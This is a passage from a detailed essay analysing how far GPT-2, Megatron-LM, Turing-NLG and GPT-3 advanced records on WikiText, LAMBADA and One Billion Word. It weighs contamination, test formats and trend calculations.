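The discontinuity formula gives GPT-2 almost no lead. The record fell from 37.2 to 18.3 in the 25 months between December 2016 and January 2019, and GPT-2 appeared one month later:

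earlier rate = ln(37.2 / 18.3) / 2.08 years = 0.341 nats per year

GPT-2's gain = ln(18.3 / 17.48) = 0.046 nats

years ahead = (0.046 − 0.028) / 0.341 = 0.05

That is a lead of less than three weeks. Dating Dauphin and colleagues' score to their 2017 conference presentation would make the earlier trend steeper and GPT-2's lead shorter. If the trend ends with Baevski and Auli instead of Transformer-XL, GPT-2 was about three months behind it.

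GPT-2 has a substantial lead only over the trend from before transformers reached the benchmark. The record improved by 0.194 nats a year between December 2016 and March 2018, and at that rate GPT-2 was 1.7 years ahead. But the benchmark had already jumped in September 2018, when Baevski and Auli's model from Facebook came in 1.8 years ahead of the same trend using only the benchmark's own training text.

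GPT-2's margin is also small enough for the testing procedure to matter. In one of Baevski and Auli's comparisons, giving a model 480 words of context before each scored block, instead of none, lowered its perplexity from 20.51 to 19.03, a drop of 0.075 nats, which is more than GPT-2's gain. In two comparisons with models trained on longer blocks, the difference was 0.034 nats. *Learning in the Recurrent State* (2024) estimates that overlapping windows lower perplexity on this benchmark by about 0.6 points, or three-quarters of the difference between Transformer-XL and GPT-2.

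De-tokenizers have a larger effect. If the 2.5 to 5 point improvement that Radford and colleagues reported applies to WikiText-103, GPT-2 would have scored about 20 or worse without de-tokenizers and would not have set a record.

The result is more impressive as a test of transfer, meaning how well a model does on text unlike its training data. WebText contained no Wikipedia pages, while the models GPT-2 was compared with had trained on 100 million words of them. GPT-2 had six times as many parameters as Transformer-XL and far more training text, and on this benchmark that roughly made up for how little of the text was written in the style of an encyclopedia.

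Four months after GPT-2, a smaller model reached a perplexity of 17.4, marginally better than GPT-2's. *Improving Neural Language Models by Segmenting, Attending, and Predicting the Future* (2019) produced it by training the released version of Transformer-XL for one more pass through WikiText-103 with a modified method, using four GPUs.

### WikiText-2: the same test articles with less training text

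Merity and colleagues also released WikiText-2, which has the same validation and test articles as WikiText-103 but only 600 training articles, or 2.1 million words. Its vocabulary is smaller too, so the marker for rare words replaces 2.6% of the text instead of 0.4%. Comparing GPT-2's results on the two benchmarks therefore shows how much the size of a jump depends on the earlier models' training data.

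On WikiText-2, GPT-2 lowered the record from 39.14 to 18.34, a gain of 0.758 nats and more than sixteen times its gain on WikiText-103. Merity and colleagues had set the first record, 80.8, in September 2016, and Gong and colleagues reached 39.14 two years later. At that rate, GPT-2 was 1.7 years ahead of the trend, compared with 1.6 years on Penn Treebank and under three weeks on WikiText-103.

GPT-2 performed about equally well on both benchmarks, as expected, since they share the same test articles. Nearly all the difference in its improvement comes from the earlier records. In September 2018, the best model on WikiText-2 had a perplexity of 39.14, while Baevski and Auli's model had 18.7 on WikiText-103, which has essentially the same test text. The benchmarks' different vocabularies affect this comparison somewhat, but someone tracking only how well any model could predict these 60 articles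 would already have expected a score close to GPT-2's.

Grave and colleagues had measured the effect of training data more directly by training similar LSTMs on both datasets. They obtained perplexities of 99.3 with WikiText-2 and 48.7 with WikiText-103. The larger training set lowered the loss by 0.712 nats, about as much as the difference between GPT-2's gains on the two benchmarks. The close match is partly luck, because the records GPT-2 beat also came from different kinds of network. If anything, the LSTM comparison understates the benefit of more data, since the model trained on WikiText-103 had to predict rare words that WikiText-2 replaces with a marker.

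Radford and colleagues' smaller models show the same contrast:

| Parameters | WikiText-2 perplexity | WikiText-103 perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Record before GPT-2 | 39.14 | 18.3 |
| 117 million | 29.41 | 37.50 |
| 345 million | 22.76 | 26.37 |
| 762 million | 19.93 | 22.05 |
| 1,542 million | 18.34 | 17.48 |

Even the smallest GPT-2 model, trained on web text, easily beat the WikiText-2 record, but only the largest, over ten times its size, beat the WikiText-103 record. Earlier models had two million words of training data for WikiText-2 and 100 million for WikiText-103.

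The scores also contain an irregularity. The three smaller models did better on WikiText-2 than on WikiText-103, which makes sense if the rare-word marker is easier to predict than the words it replaces, but the largest model did worse. On WikiText-2, as on Penn Treebank, the gain per doubling shrank with each increase in model size. On WikiText-103, it fell from 0.23 to 0.16 nats and then rose back to 0.23 for the last step. If that last gain had shrunk in the same proportion as on WikiText-2, GPT-2 would have scored about 19.7 and missed the record. A different test procedure for the largest model could produce this pattern, but other causes are possible, and Radford and colleagues offer no explanation alongside the scores.

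### Overlap between training and test text

Removing Wikipedia from WebText did not remove every passage that also appears in Wikipedia, because Wikipedia and other websites quote each other. Radford and colleagues searched WebText for eight-word sequences from the test sets, ignoring capitalization and punctuation so that small differences would not hide a match. They used a Bloom filter, a compact index that can report false matches, and limited its false-match rate to at most one in 100 million lookups. They checked this with a million generated strings and found no matches.

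| Test set | Overlap with its own training set | Overlap with WebText |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 9.09% | 2.42% |
| WikiText-2 | 0.66% | 1.63% |
| Penn Treebank | 2.67% | 0.88% |

The earlier record holders on WikiText-103 had more opportunity than GPT-2 to benefit from memorization. Radford and colleagues found that one of the 60 test articles is also in the benchmark's training set. They attribute much of the remaining overlap to Wikipedia editors reusing paragraphs in related articles, such as those on battles of the Korean War.

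The duplicated article alone could matter when the margins are this small. If the article is of average length, memorizing it perfectly would lower a model's loss by about one-sixtieth. For Transformer-XL that is 0.048 nats, almost exactly the amount by which GPT-2 beat it. Perfect memorization is unlikely, so the real effect was probably smaller.

Radford and colleagues inspected the overlapping sequences and found that many were common phrases rather than copied passages, though there were also longer matches from duplicated text. They concluded that overlap with WebText gave GPT-2 a small but consistent benefit. They also found that GPT-2 performed similarly on its training text and on held-out WebText pages, and that performance on both improved together as models grew. This suggests that GPT-2 had not memorized much of its training data.

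### Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG

The next large improvement came in September 2019 from Nvidia's Megatron-LM, which has 8.3 billion parameters, over five times as many as GPT-2. The model was too large to train on one GPU, so Shoeybi and colleagues split the calculations within each layer among eight GPUs, which exchanged partial results. They ran 64 copies of this arrangement in parallel, using 512 GPUs in total. At the speed they report, training took about nine days.

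Megatron-LM's training data was 174 GB of text after near-duplicates were removed, over four times as much as WebText. It combined a public recreation of WebText with news articles, stories from Common Crawl and Wikipedia. Shoeybi and colleagues describe the results as zero-shot because they did no further training for the benchmark. However, because the data included Wikipedia, Megatron-LM was trained on the kind of text in the test, which was mostly absent from GPT-2's training data. The researchers removed the WikiText-103 test articles but do not say that they removed the benchmark's training articles.

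Megatron-LM scored a perplexity of 10.81 per word, or about 8.7 per fragment. Shoeybi and colleagues undid the benchmark's formatting, as Radford and colleagues had done, and used windows of 1,024 fragments that moved forward 32 at a time. They scored only the last 32 fragments in each window, so nearly every prediction had at least 992 fragments of context.

Size accounts for only part of the 0.48 nats by which Megatron-LM beat GPT-2. A Megatron-LM with 355 million parameters scored 19.31, while OpenAI's model of almost the same size scored 26.37. That difference of 0.31 nats must come from the training data, the length of training or the test procedure. A Megatron-LM with 2.5 billion parameters scored 12.76, and interpolating between the two Megatron-LM versions suggests that one the size of GPT-2 would have scored about 14. On that estimate, a little under half of the improvement came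 from factors other than size.

Some researchers suspected that the test text had leaked into the training data. *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (November 2019) cites Megatron-LM's score but says it is unclear how much of the test set was in such large training collections. It compares its own model, which scored 17.6, only with others trained on WikiText-103. Shoeybi and colleagues report that at most 10.8% of the eight-word sequences in the test text also occur in their training data. Since 9.09% already occur in WikiText-103's own training set, leakage is unlikely to explain Megatron-LM's score.

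Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, a model with 17 billion parameters, on February 10, 2020, according to BigDATAwire's *Microsoft Details Massive, 17-Billion Parameter Language Model* (2020). Microsoft's *Turing-NLG* says the company trained the model on the same type of data and for the same number of steps as Megatron-LM to make the results comparable. Both models therefore processed about 157 billion tokens. Microsoft combined Nvidia's software with its own, which reduced the number of GPUs it needed from 1,024 to 256. *Bigger is Better*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives Turing-NLG's perplexity as 10.21. That means doubling the model's size gained 0.057 nats, slightly more than GPT-2 gained over Transformer-XL.

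Compared with the trend from December 2016 to January 2019, Megatron-LM was about 0.9 years ahead and Turing-NLG about 0.6. These leads are short partly because that trend includes Baevski and Auli's jump. Against the slower trend that ended in March 2018, Megatron-LM was 3.6 years ahead.

Models trained without outside text have not done as well. Shoeybi and colleagues list 15.79 as the best earlier score, although it comes from a paper published two months after theirs first appeared. The paper's model, by Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues, searches its training text for similar passages when making predictions. *Advancing State of the Art in Language Modeling* (2023) combined several models trained on WikiText-103 and reached 13.29, still 0.21 nats worse than Megatron-LM's score from four years earlier.

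### Why GPT-3 has no score

GPT-3 appeared three months after Turing-NLG and was ten times as large, but Brown and colleagues did not report its scores on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 or two other Wikipedia-based benchmarks because of contamination. Nvidia had avoided this problem by removing 60 articles before training.

Outside researchers cannot fix this by running the test themselves. With access to the probabilities GPT-3 gives to each token, they could calculate a perplexity, but they could not tell from it how much of the result came from skill at prediction and how much from memorization of the test articles.

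Test-set contamination could badly distort GPT-3's score. If each further doubling in size brought the same gain as the step from Megatron-LM to Turing-NLG, an uncontaminated GPT-3 would score about 8.5, or 0.19 nats better than Turing-NLG. This rough extrapolation ignores diminishing returns and differences in training data. Memorizing one-tenth of the test text word for word would lower the loss by about 0.2 nats, as much as the entire expected gain. A score of 8.5 would put GPT-3 about 0.9 years ahead of the 2016 to 2019 trend, compared with 4.6 years on Penn Treebank.

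## LAMBADA: large gains whose size depends on the metric and the test format

The LAMBADA benchmark requires a model to supply the last word of a passage from a novel. GPT-2 lowered the record perplexity from 99.8 to 8.63, by far its largest gain in nats on any benchmark, but raised the record accuracy only from 59.23% to 63.24%. GPT-3 then reached 76.2% with no examples in its prompt and 86.4% when the prompt presented the task as filling in a blank. Slightly more than half of GPT-3's gain over the previous record came from that change of format.

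### The dataset

*The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) tests whether a model can use more than the current sentence. It uses passages whose last word people can guess after reading the whole passage, but not after reading only the final sentence. In one passage, a woman tells a man that she has already focused on her friend and he only needs to click the shutter. In the last sentence, he nods, throws his cigarette away and takes the camera. The word to guess is "camera", and the last sentence alone gives little reason to guess it.

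The passages come from a collection that includes unpublished novels, which limits how much general knowledge or familiarity with famous books can help. Paperno and colleagues used half of the 5,325 novels as training text, a total of 203 million words, and took the test passages from the other half, so a model cannot learn about a passage's characters from the training text. Each passage consists of a final sentence and enough complete sentences before it to provide at least 50 words and punctuation marks, and the average passage has 75.

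The researchers selected LAMBADA's passages in two stages. First, they ran four simple language models on each passage and discarded it if any model gave the last word a probability of 0.00175 or more. Then they paid one person to read the whole passage except its last word and guess that word. If the guess was right, a second person tried. If both succeeded, ten other people tried to guess the word from the final sentence alone, with three attempts each. The passage entered the dataset only if all ten failed. About one in 25 of the passages shown to people passed, leaving 10,022, of which 5,153 form the test set.

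This selection favours words that readers can find earlier in the passage. The answer, or another form of it, appears there in more than 80% of LAMBADA passages, compared with under 15% of the passages that entered the human stage. Nearly half the answers are proper nouns, mostly characters' names. Doing well on the test therefore depends heavily on picking the right word from the preceding text. That can still be difficult, for instance when three people are talking and the reader must work out who speaks next.

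LAMBADA perplexity covers only the last word of each passage, whereas perplexity on Penn Treebank and WikiText-103 averages over every word. Accuracy is the share of passages for which the model's top prediction is exactly the original word. Paperno and colleagues preferred accuracy because people had shown they could name the exact word. Neither measure gives credit for a synonym that fits equally well.

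### Scores before GPT-2

None of the language models in the original paper got more than 0.1% of the answers right. An LSTM scored 0%, but 21.9% on unselected passages from the same novels. Picking a random capitalized word from the passage scored 7.3%, because many of the answers are names.

The selection process explains much of this failure. A probability below 0.00175 corresponds to a perplexity above 571 (1 divided by 0.00175), so all four filter models exceeded that perplexity on every passage. Paperno and colleagues tested different models, but some were of the same types as the filters, and they acknowledged that standard language models were bound to fail by design. The benchmark's starting scores therefore understate the models' general ability, and part of the later progress came from testing models that differed from the filters.

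The best perplexity in the original paper was 768, from a model that counts short word sequences and has a cache of recent words. Without the cache, the model scored 3,125. In December 2016, Grave and colleagues, whose cache had also helped on WikiText-103, published a perplexity of 99.8, which Radford and colleagues list as the record before GPT-2.

*Broad Context Language Modeling as Reading Comprehension* (Chu, 2016) improved on the record of 7.3% accuracy by treating LAMBADA as a reading-comprehension test, in which the model must choose its answer from the words in the passage. This restriction makes some passages impossible to answer, but it removes almost all of the wrong answers that an ordinary language model has to consider. By 2018, a system of this kind by Hoang and colleagues had reached 59.23%. The best ordinary language model, published the same year by Dehghani and colleagues,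 scored 19%.

### GPT-2's perplexity

Radford and colleagues tested all four of their models on LAMBADA without training them on the benchmark's novels:

| Model | Perplexity | Gain per doubling of size (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records before GPT-2 | 99.8 | | 59.23% |
| 117 million parameters | 35.13 | | 45.99% |
| 345 million parameters | 15.60 | 0.52 | 55.48% |
| 762 million parameters | 10.87 | 0.32 | 60.12% |
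| 1,542 million parameters (GPT-2) | 8.63 | 0.23 | 63.24% |

Even the smallest model reduced the record perplexity by almost two-thirds. Its share of the total gain is:

GPT-2's gain = ln(99.8 / 8.63) = 2.45 nats

smallest model's gain = ln(99.8 / 35.13) = 1.04 nats

share = 1.04 / 2.45 = 43%

The smallest model has the same architecture and size as the original GPT, which OpenAI had published in 2018, so models of that size were not new in February 2019. But the perplexity record was 26 months old, and language models had improved a lot since then, as the transformer results on WikiText-103 show. Much of the 43% is probably earlier progress that nobody had measured on this benchmark. The other 1.40 nats came from training a larger model on the same text.

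Radford and colleagues also used a version of LAMBADA without preprocessing, while the examples in the original paper have artificial spaces, such as one between "I" and "'ve". If artificial formatting had raised GPT-2's perplexity by the same 2.5 to 5 points as on other benchmarks, it would have been between 11.1 and 13.6, which is 0.25 to 0.46 nats worse. A difference that large would matter on most benchmarks, but it is less than a fifth of GPT-2's gain on LAMBADA.

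The 2.45-nat gain on LAMBADA is not directly comparable to GPT-2's 0.26-nat gain on Penn Treebank. LAMBADA scores only words that simple models found almost impossible to predict, so there was more room to improve. Each doubling of model size also gained roughly twice as much on LAMBADA as on Penn Treebank.

Converting the gain to years of progress would normally correct for such differences, but LAMBADA has no usable earlier trend in perplexity. The record fell from 768 to 99.8 between June and December 2016, a rate of 4.1 nats a year. At that rate, perplexity would have reached 1, or perfect prediction, in early 2018. The discontinuity formula would then put GPT-2 about a year and a half behind a trend that no model could have followed. The 2016 drop came mostly from better use of words already in the passage, and that kind of improvement cannot continue at the same pace.

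### GPT-2's accuracy and the stop-word filter

GPT-2 initially got 52.66% of the answers right. Radford and colleagues found that most of its wrong predictions could plausibly come next but could not end the sentence. For example, one passage in the original paper ends with a man saying that after his mother's death he became lonely. A model might give "a" or "very" a higher probability than "lonely", because either could follow "became" and nothing in the input shows that the next word is the last.

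Radford and colleagues added a filter that stops the model from answering with stop words (common words such as "the", "a" and "of"). This raised accuracy by 10.6 points, to 63.24%, with no change to the model. Very few LAMBADA answers are stop words, so the filter supplies information about the test that GPT-2 could not get from the passage.

How much GPT-2 improved accuracy depends on both the filter and the earlier system used for comparison:

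| Comparison | Earlier score | GPT-2's score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier language model, no filter | 19% | 52.66% | +33.7 |
| Best earlier system of any kind, no filter | 59.23% | 52.66% | −6.6 |
| Best earlier system of any kind, with filter | 59.23% | 63.24% | +4.0 |

Without the filter, GPT-2 would not have set an accuracy record. But the earlier record also depended on special information about the test, because Hoang and colleagues' system could choose only words from the passage. That restriction would have hurt GPT-2. Radford and colleagues found that 19% of the answers are not in the passage, so a model restricted this way cannot score above 81%. Comparing Hoang and colleagues' 59.23% with GPT-2's 63.24% is reasonable because each system had some help, but the first is a specialized reading-comprehension system and the second is a general language model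 that had never trained on the benchmark.

Among language models alone, the jump is much larger, but how many years of progress it represents depends on the scale. The record accuracy rose from 0.1% in June 2016 to 19% in July 2018, or about nine points a year. GPT-2 gained 33.7 points in the next seven months, which puts it about three years ahead of that trend. Progress can also be measured by the odds of a correct answer, which are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. On that scale, going from 0.1% to 1% is as large a gain as going from 50% to 91%. The odds had been growing by a factor of about 14 a year, and GPT-2's score falls almost exactly on that trend.

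The odds calculation starts from a score of 0.1%, or about five correct answers, which was artificially low because of how the passages were selected. The calculation therefore probably exaggerates the earlier progress and understates GPT-2's lead. But the three-year figure relies on the same two earlier data points and assumes, without evidence, that progress in percentage points is steady even when scores start near zero. GPT-2 was clearly much better than earlier language models at this task, but there are too few earlier results to estimate its lead in years reliably.

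### The argument over diminishing returns

After GPT-2, the record rose slowly. Megatron-LM reached about 66.5%, and Turing-NLG reached 68.0% in February 2020. That year, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues pointed out that Turing-NLG was twice the size of Megatron-LM but scored only 1.5 points higher. They argued that using ever more hardware and data was not the way forward.

Brown and colleagues answered this argument directly in the GPT-3 paper. They reported a zero-shot accuracy of 76.2%, eight points above Turing-NLG, and concluded that the path was still promising. Accuracy had risen by 4.8 points a year from GPT-2 to Turing-NLG, and at that rate GPT-3's result came about a year and a half early.

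"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports results for eight GPT-3 models of different sizes, all trained on the same amount of text. The one with 13 billion parameters scored 72.5% zero-shot on LAMBADA, 4.5 points above Turing-NLG, which has 17 billion. More than half of the largest GPT-3 model's eight-point gain over Turing-NLG must therefore come from differences in the training data, the length of training or the test procedure, rather than from additional parameters. GPT-3's models processed nearly twice as many tokens as Turing-NLG.

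Going from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters added the other 3.7 points. That is about one point per doubling, less than the 1.5 points that Bisk and colleagues had considered disappointing. Measured in accuracy, returns to size were diminishing, and GPT-3 gained as much as it did partly because it was so much larger. But accuracy has a maximum, so each further point removes a larger share of the remaining errors. The 3.7-point gain reduced the error rate from 27.5% to 23.8%, or by about one-seventh.

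Perplexity gains slowed in a similar way. GPT-3's zero-shot perplexity of 3.00 improves on GPT-2's by 1.06 nats, or about 0.15 nats per doubling of parameters. The gain per doubling had already fallen from 0.52 to 0.32 to 0.23 nats across the four GPT-2 models, and Penn Treebank shows a matching pattern.

Brown and colleagues also accepted part of the case against scale. Among GPT-3's limitations, they cited Bisk and colleagues on language models' lack of connection to experience of the physical world, and wrote that scaling up text prediction alone would probably reach its limits. They disagreed that LAMBADA showed those limits had already been reached.

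### The fill-in-the-blank prompt

The few-shot setting offered another way to show the model that one word was missing. Brown and colleagues replaced the last word of each passage with a blank, followed by a full stop, an arrow and the answer. One of their illustrations is "Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend ____. → Bob". The full stop shows that the sentence ends after the missing word, and the solved examples show that each answer is a single word. LAMBADA has no labelled training passages, so they drew the 15 examples for each test passage from its development set.

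GPT-3 scored 86.4% in this setting. Its perplexity fell from 3.00 to 1.92, so the typical probability of the correct word rose from 33% to 52%. The same format made the smallest model much worse:

| Parameters | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 42.7% | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| 350 million | 54.3% | 47.1% | 40.4% |
| 1.3 billion | 63.6% | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| 2.7 billion | 67.1% | 61.1% | 78.1% |
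| 13 billion | 72.5% | 69.0% | 81.3% |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |

In the zero-shot test, a model only has to continue ordinary prose, as it was trained to do. In the fill-in-the-blank format, the answer comes after the sentence has ended, so continuing the text as ordinary prose no longer naturally produces it. The model has to infer from the examples that it should supply the missing word. A small model that can't do this loses the benefit of the familiar format and gains nothing from the blank.

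One example was not enough even for the largest model, which scored 72.5% one-shot. Brown and colleagues suggest that all the models may need several examples to recognize the pattern. The benefit of further examples did not grow evenly with model size. The 760-million-parameter model scored 63.2% few-shot, higher than the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Between 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, few-shot accuracy rose by 21 points, while zero-shot accuracy rose by only 3.5.

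Record comparisons on LAMBADA need to state the test format, as the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model shows. Brown and colleagues note that with a few-shot prompt it beat Turing-NLG, a model six times as large. In the zero-shot setting it scored 67.1%, slightly below Turing-NLG's 68.0%, so its advantage came entirely from the few-shot prompt.

### How much came from the model and how much from the format

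Another result in the GPT-3 paper makes it possible to divide the gain more finely. In their check for contamination, Brown and colleagues also list a score of 77.8% for LAMBADA without blanks. If that test otherwise used the same few-shot setup, the eighteen-point gain over Turing-NLG divides as follows:

| System and format | Accuracy | Added points |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-NLG | 68.0% | |
| GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters, zero-shot | 72.5% | 4.5 |
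| GPT-3, zero-shot | 76.2% | 3.7 |
| GPT-3 with examples but no blanks | 77.8% | 1.6 |
| GPT-3 with examples and blanks | 86.4% | 8.6 |

The better model accounts for 8.2 points of the gain and the better-specified task for 10.2. Examples alone helped little. Most of the prompt's benefit came from showing GPT-3 where the sentence ended, which is roughly the information the stop-word filter had given GPT-2. That filter raised GPT-2's score by 10.6 points, about as much as the prompt raised GPT-3's.

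That similarity allows a fairer comparison between the two models. With either kind of help, accuracy rose from GPT-2's 63.24% to GPT-3's 86.4%, a gain of 23.2 points. Without help, it rose from 52.66% to 76.2%, a gain of 23.5 points. The second comparison assumes that Brown and colleagues did not use a stop-word filter in their zero-shot test. They mention such filters only as an earlier solution to the problem. Comparing GPT-2 with help to GPT-3 without it would give a gain of about 13 points, and the reverse would give about 34.

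The division between model and format is not exact, because the format helps only models that can use it. The fill-in-the-blank format lowers the accuracy of a 125-million-parameter model by more than 20 points, so part of the 10.2 points reflects an ability that GPT-3 has and the smallest models lack. That ability is learning the rules of a test from examples, which is different from predicting the end of a story. The zero-shot score of 76.2% is therefore more relevant to a trend in text prediction. The few-shot score better measures how often GPT-3 can identify the word when the task is clear, and it came 3.6 years ahead of the trend from GPT-2 to Turing-NLG.

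### Test passages in the training data

Radford and colleagues found that only about one in 200 LAMBADA test passages overlapped significantly with GPT-2's training data. Leaving out every passage with any overlap changed GPT-2's perplexity from 8.6 to 8.7 and its accuracy from 63.2% to 62.9%.

GPT-3 had far more overlap. Before training, Brown and colleagues searched their data for any sequence of 13 words that also occurred in a benchmark. They removed each match along with 200 characters around it, and discarded a document if this would have split it into more than ten pieces. They skipped sequences that occurred in more than ten training documents, because most of these were common phrases or legal boilerplate. A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books, so some overlapping text remained. This mattered especially for LAMBADA, because its passages come from novels and about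 16% of GPT-3's training text came from two collections of books on the internet.

They then measured the remaining overlap, counting a test passage as contaminated if it shared any 13-word sequence with the training data. By this standard, 2,209 of LAMBADA's 5,153 test passages, or 43%, were contaminated. A shared sequence does not necessarily include the answer, and manual inspection showed that the matches on many other benchmarks were harmless, but Brown and colleagues found that much of the contamination on LAMBADA was genuine.

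It seems to have made little difference to the score:

| Prompt | Contaminated passages | Clean passages | All passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| With blanks | 86.9% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| Without blanks | 78.5% | 77.2% | 77.8% |

With this many passages, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about one point between the two groups, so neither result is strong evidence that memorization helped. Reciting a memorized passage is also less useful in the blank format, because the model has to produce the missing word after an arrow instead of continuing the sentence. This could explain why the difference is slightly larger without blanks, but the numbers are too close to tell.

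Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison could hide a benefit from memorization if the clean passages happened to be easier than the contaminated ones. They consider this unlikely because contamination made almost no difference on most of their benchmarks, and because small models, which can memorize less, showed a similar pattern. The hidden benefit would also have to be very large to change the conclusion, because GPT-3 scored 18 points above the previous record on clean passages alone.

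### How much room remained after GPT-3

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 puts human performance on LAMBADA at 95% accuracy or more and a perplexity of about 1 to 2. GPT-3's few-shot perplexity of 1.92 is within that range, but its accuracy of 86.4% is almost nine points below 95%. The human figures are approximate. Two readers guessed the last word of every passage exactly before it was included in the dataset, but another reader might choose a different word that fits just as well, which LAMBADA would count as wrong.

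In 2020, LAMBADA was close to saturated by perplexity but still had some room for improvement by accuracy. Perplexity cannot fall below 1, so no model after GPT-3 could improve on its few-shot result by more than 0.65 nats. Both earlier gains were larger. GPT-2 had improved on the previous record by 2.45 nats, and GPT-3's few-shot result had improved on GPT-2's by another 1.50.

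## One Billion Word and the character-level tests: a failure and two modest records

GPT-2 set records on seven of the eight text-prediction datasets in OpenAI's tests. The exception was the One Billion Word Benchmark, a large collection of news sentences, where its perplexity of 42.16 was nearly twice the record of 21.8 and only slightly better than the best score of 2013. On enwik8 and text8, which score Wikipedia text character by character, GPT-2 lowered the record loss by 6% and 9%. The limited earlier evidence suggests a lead of months rather than years. GPT-3 has no published score on any of the three because much of their text was in its training data.

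### The One Billion Word Benchmark

In *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (2013), Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues wanted a free dataset large enough to show which methods still worked when text was plentiful. They took English news text distributed by a 2011 machine-translation workshop and removed duplicate sentences, which cut it from about 2.9 billion words to 0.8 billion. They then shuffled the sentences, split them into 100 parts and held one part out. The test set is about 160,000 words from that part. The vocabulary has 793,471 entries, compared with 10,000 for Penn Treebank, and only 0.28% of test words fall outside it, so a model has to predict almost every name and number as written.

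Chelba and colleagues' five-gram model scored 67.6. Their best recurrent network reached 51.3 after ten days of training, and a weighted average of all their models' probabilities reached 43.8. *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016) made the largest advance, with bigger LSTMs and networks that build a word's representation from its spelling. It lowered the best single-model score from 51.3 to 30.0 and the best score for a combination of models from 41.0 to 23.7. *Transformer-XL* (2019) reports 21.8.

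| Date | Result | Perplexity | Loss (nats per word) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | Chelba and colleagues, combined models | 43.8 | 3.78 |
| February 2016 | Jozefowicz and colleagues, combined models | 23.7 | 3.17 |
| January 2019 | Transformer-XL | 21.8 | 3.08 |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 42.16 | 3.74 |

The discontinuity formula gives GPT-2 a negative lead:

earlier rate = ln(43.8 / 21.8) / 5.08 years = 0.137 nats per year

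GPT-2's gain = ln(21.8 / 42.16) = −0.660 nats

years ahead = (−0.660 − 0.011) / 0.137 = −4.9

A larger model of the same kind might not have closed the gap. Across OpenAI's four model sizes, perplexity fell from 75.20 to 55.72, 44.58 and 42.16. Each of the first two steps reduced the loss by about 0.19 nats per doubling of parameters, but the last reduced it by only 0.05. Matching Transformer-XL would have taken a model about ten times the size of GPT-2 at the earlier rate, or about 4,000 times the size at the rate of the last step. GPT-3 was 114 times the size. If its perplexity had fallen from GPT-2's by the same proportion here as on Penn Treebank, it would have scored about 24, still worse than the 2019 record.

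### Why GPT-2 fell short

Radford and colleagues say GPT-2 likely failed to set a record on One Billion Word because the benchmark has the largest training set of any they used, and because shuffling its sentences removes all long-range structure.

The training-set explanation fits the pattern across the word-level benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Words of training text | Record before GPT-2 | GPT-2 | Gain (nats per word) |
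|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.9 million | 46.54 | 35.76 | 0.26 |
| WikiText-2 | 2.1 million | 39.14 | 18.34 | 0.76 |
| WikiText-103 | 103 million | 18.3 | 17.48 | 0.05 |
| One Billion Word | 829 million | 21.8 | 42.16 | −0.66 |

GPT-2's advantage shrinks as its competitors get more training text, except on Penn Treebank, perhaps because that benchmark's odd formatting hurt GPT-2 more. At about six bytes per word, WebText's 40 GB is some seven billion words. That is only eight or nine times the size of One Billion Word's training text, and most of it is not news. Jozefowicz and colleagues made a related point in 2016, that overfitting was the main characteristic of Penn Treebank but not the main limitation of language modelling in general.

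Training set size probably does not explain the whole deficit. GPT-2's gain fell by 0.71 nats from WikiText-2 to WikiText-103, which has 49 times as much training text. If the gain falls by the same amount with each doubling of training text, the eightfold increase from WikiText-103 to One Billion Word should have reduced it by about 0.38 nats. The actual fall was also 0.71 nats. The calculation is crude because it compares encyclopedia articles with news, but it suggests that almost half of the fall had other causes.

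Shuffling is one of them, though its effect is less direct than it might seem. Chelba and colleagues warned from the start that the benchmark was unsuitable for testing models that use context beyond the sentence. *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* (2017) confirms that such context matters little here. An LSTM did slightly better when it treated each sentence as independent, and one that could see only about a dozen preceding words nearly matched one with no limit. GPT-2's window of 1,024 tokens therefore didn't help it on this test. But Transformer-XL, which was also designed to use long context, was tested on the same shuffled sentences and still scored 21.8, so shuffling explains why GPT-2 had no advantage but not why it did so much worse.

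Shuffling can explain the deficit only if it hurt GPT-2 more than its competitors, and there are reasons to think it did. GPT-2 was trained on whole web pages, where one sentence usually relates to the next. Models trained on the benchmark learned to ignore the previous sentence and to predict the opening words of a sentence without relevant context.

Models trained on the benchmark had another advantage. Chelba and colleagues shuffled the sentences before setting some aside for testing, so the test sentences come from the same pool of news articles as the training sentences. A model trained on the benchmark has probably read other sentences about the same people and events, sometimes from the same article. Consistent with this, Radford and colleagues found 13.19% of the test set's eight-word sequences in the benchmark's own training set, the highest figure for any of the six datasets they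 checked, and 3.75% in WebText. If the earlier models had memorized that extra 9.4% perfectly, it would account for about 0.32 nats, or half of GPT-2's deficit. Many of the matches are probably stock phrases that any good model predicts easily, so the true effect must be smaller.

The age of the benchmark's news may also have hurt GPT-2's score. The news dates from 2011 or earlier, while WebText includes pages linked as late as December 2017. Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021) argue in *No News is Good News* that news is a poor basis for measuring language modelling because its subject matter keeps changing, and they report that scores on this benchmark get worse as the training text shifts over time.

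All of these causes except the lost context depend on how closely the training text resembles the test. One Billion Word is the benchmark where GPT-2's competitors had plenty of training text of exactly the right kind, and general web text did not make up for that advantage. The result is good evidence that GPT-2 was not simply better than every earlier model at predicting English. It is weaker evidence about the trend in general ability, because a model trained on 0.8 billion words of shuffled news would presumably do badly on almost anything else.

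### enwik8 and text8

enwik8 is the first 100 million bytes of a copy of Wikipedia, with the markup left in. By convention researchers train on the first 90 million bytes, use the next five million to choose settings and test on the last five million. text8 comes from the same source but keeps only the 26 lower-case letters and the space. Scores are in bits per byte for enwik8 and bits per character for text8.

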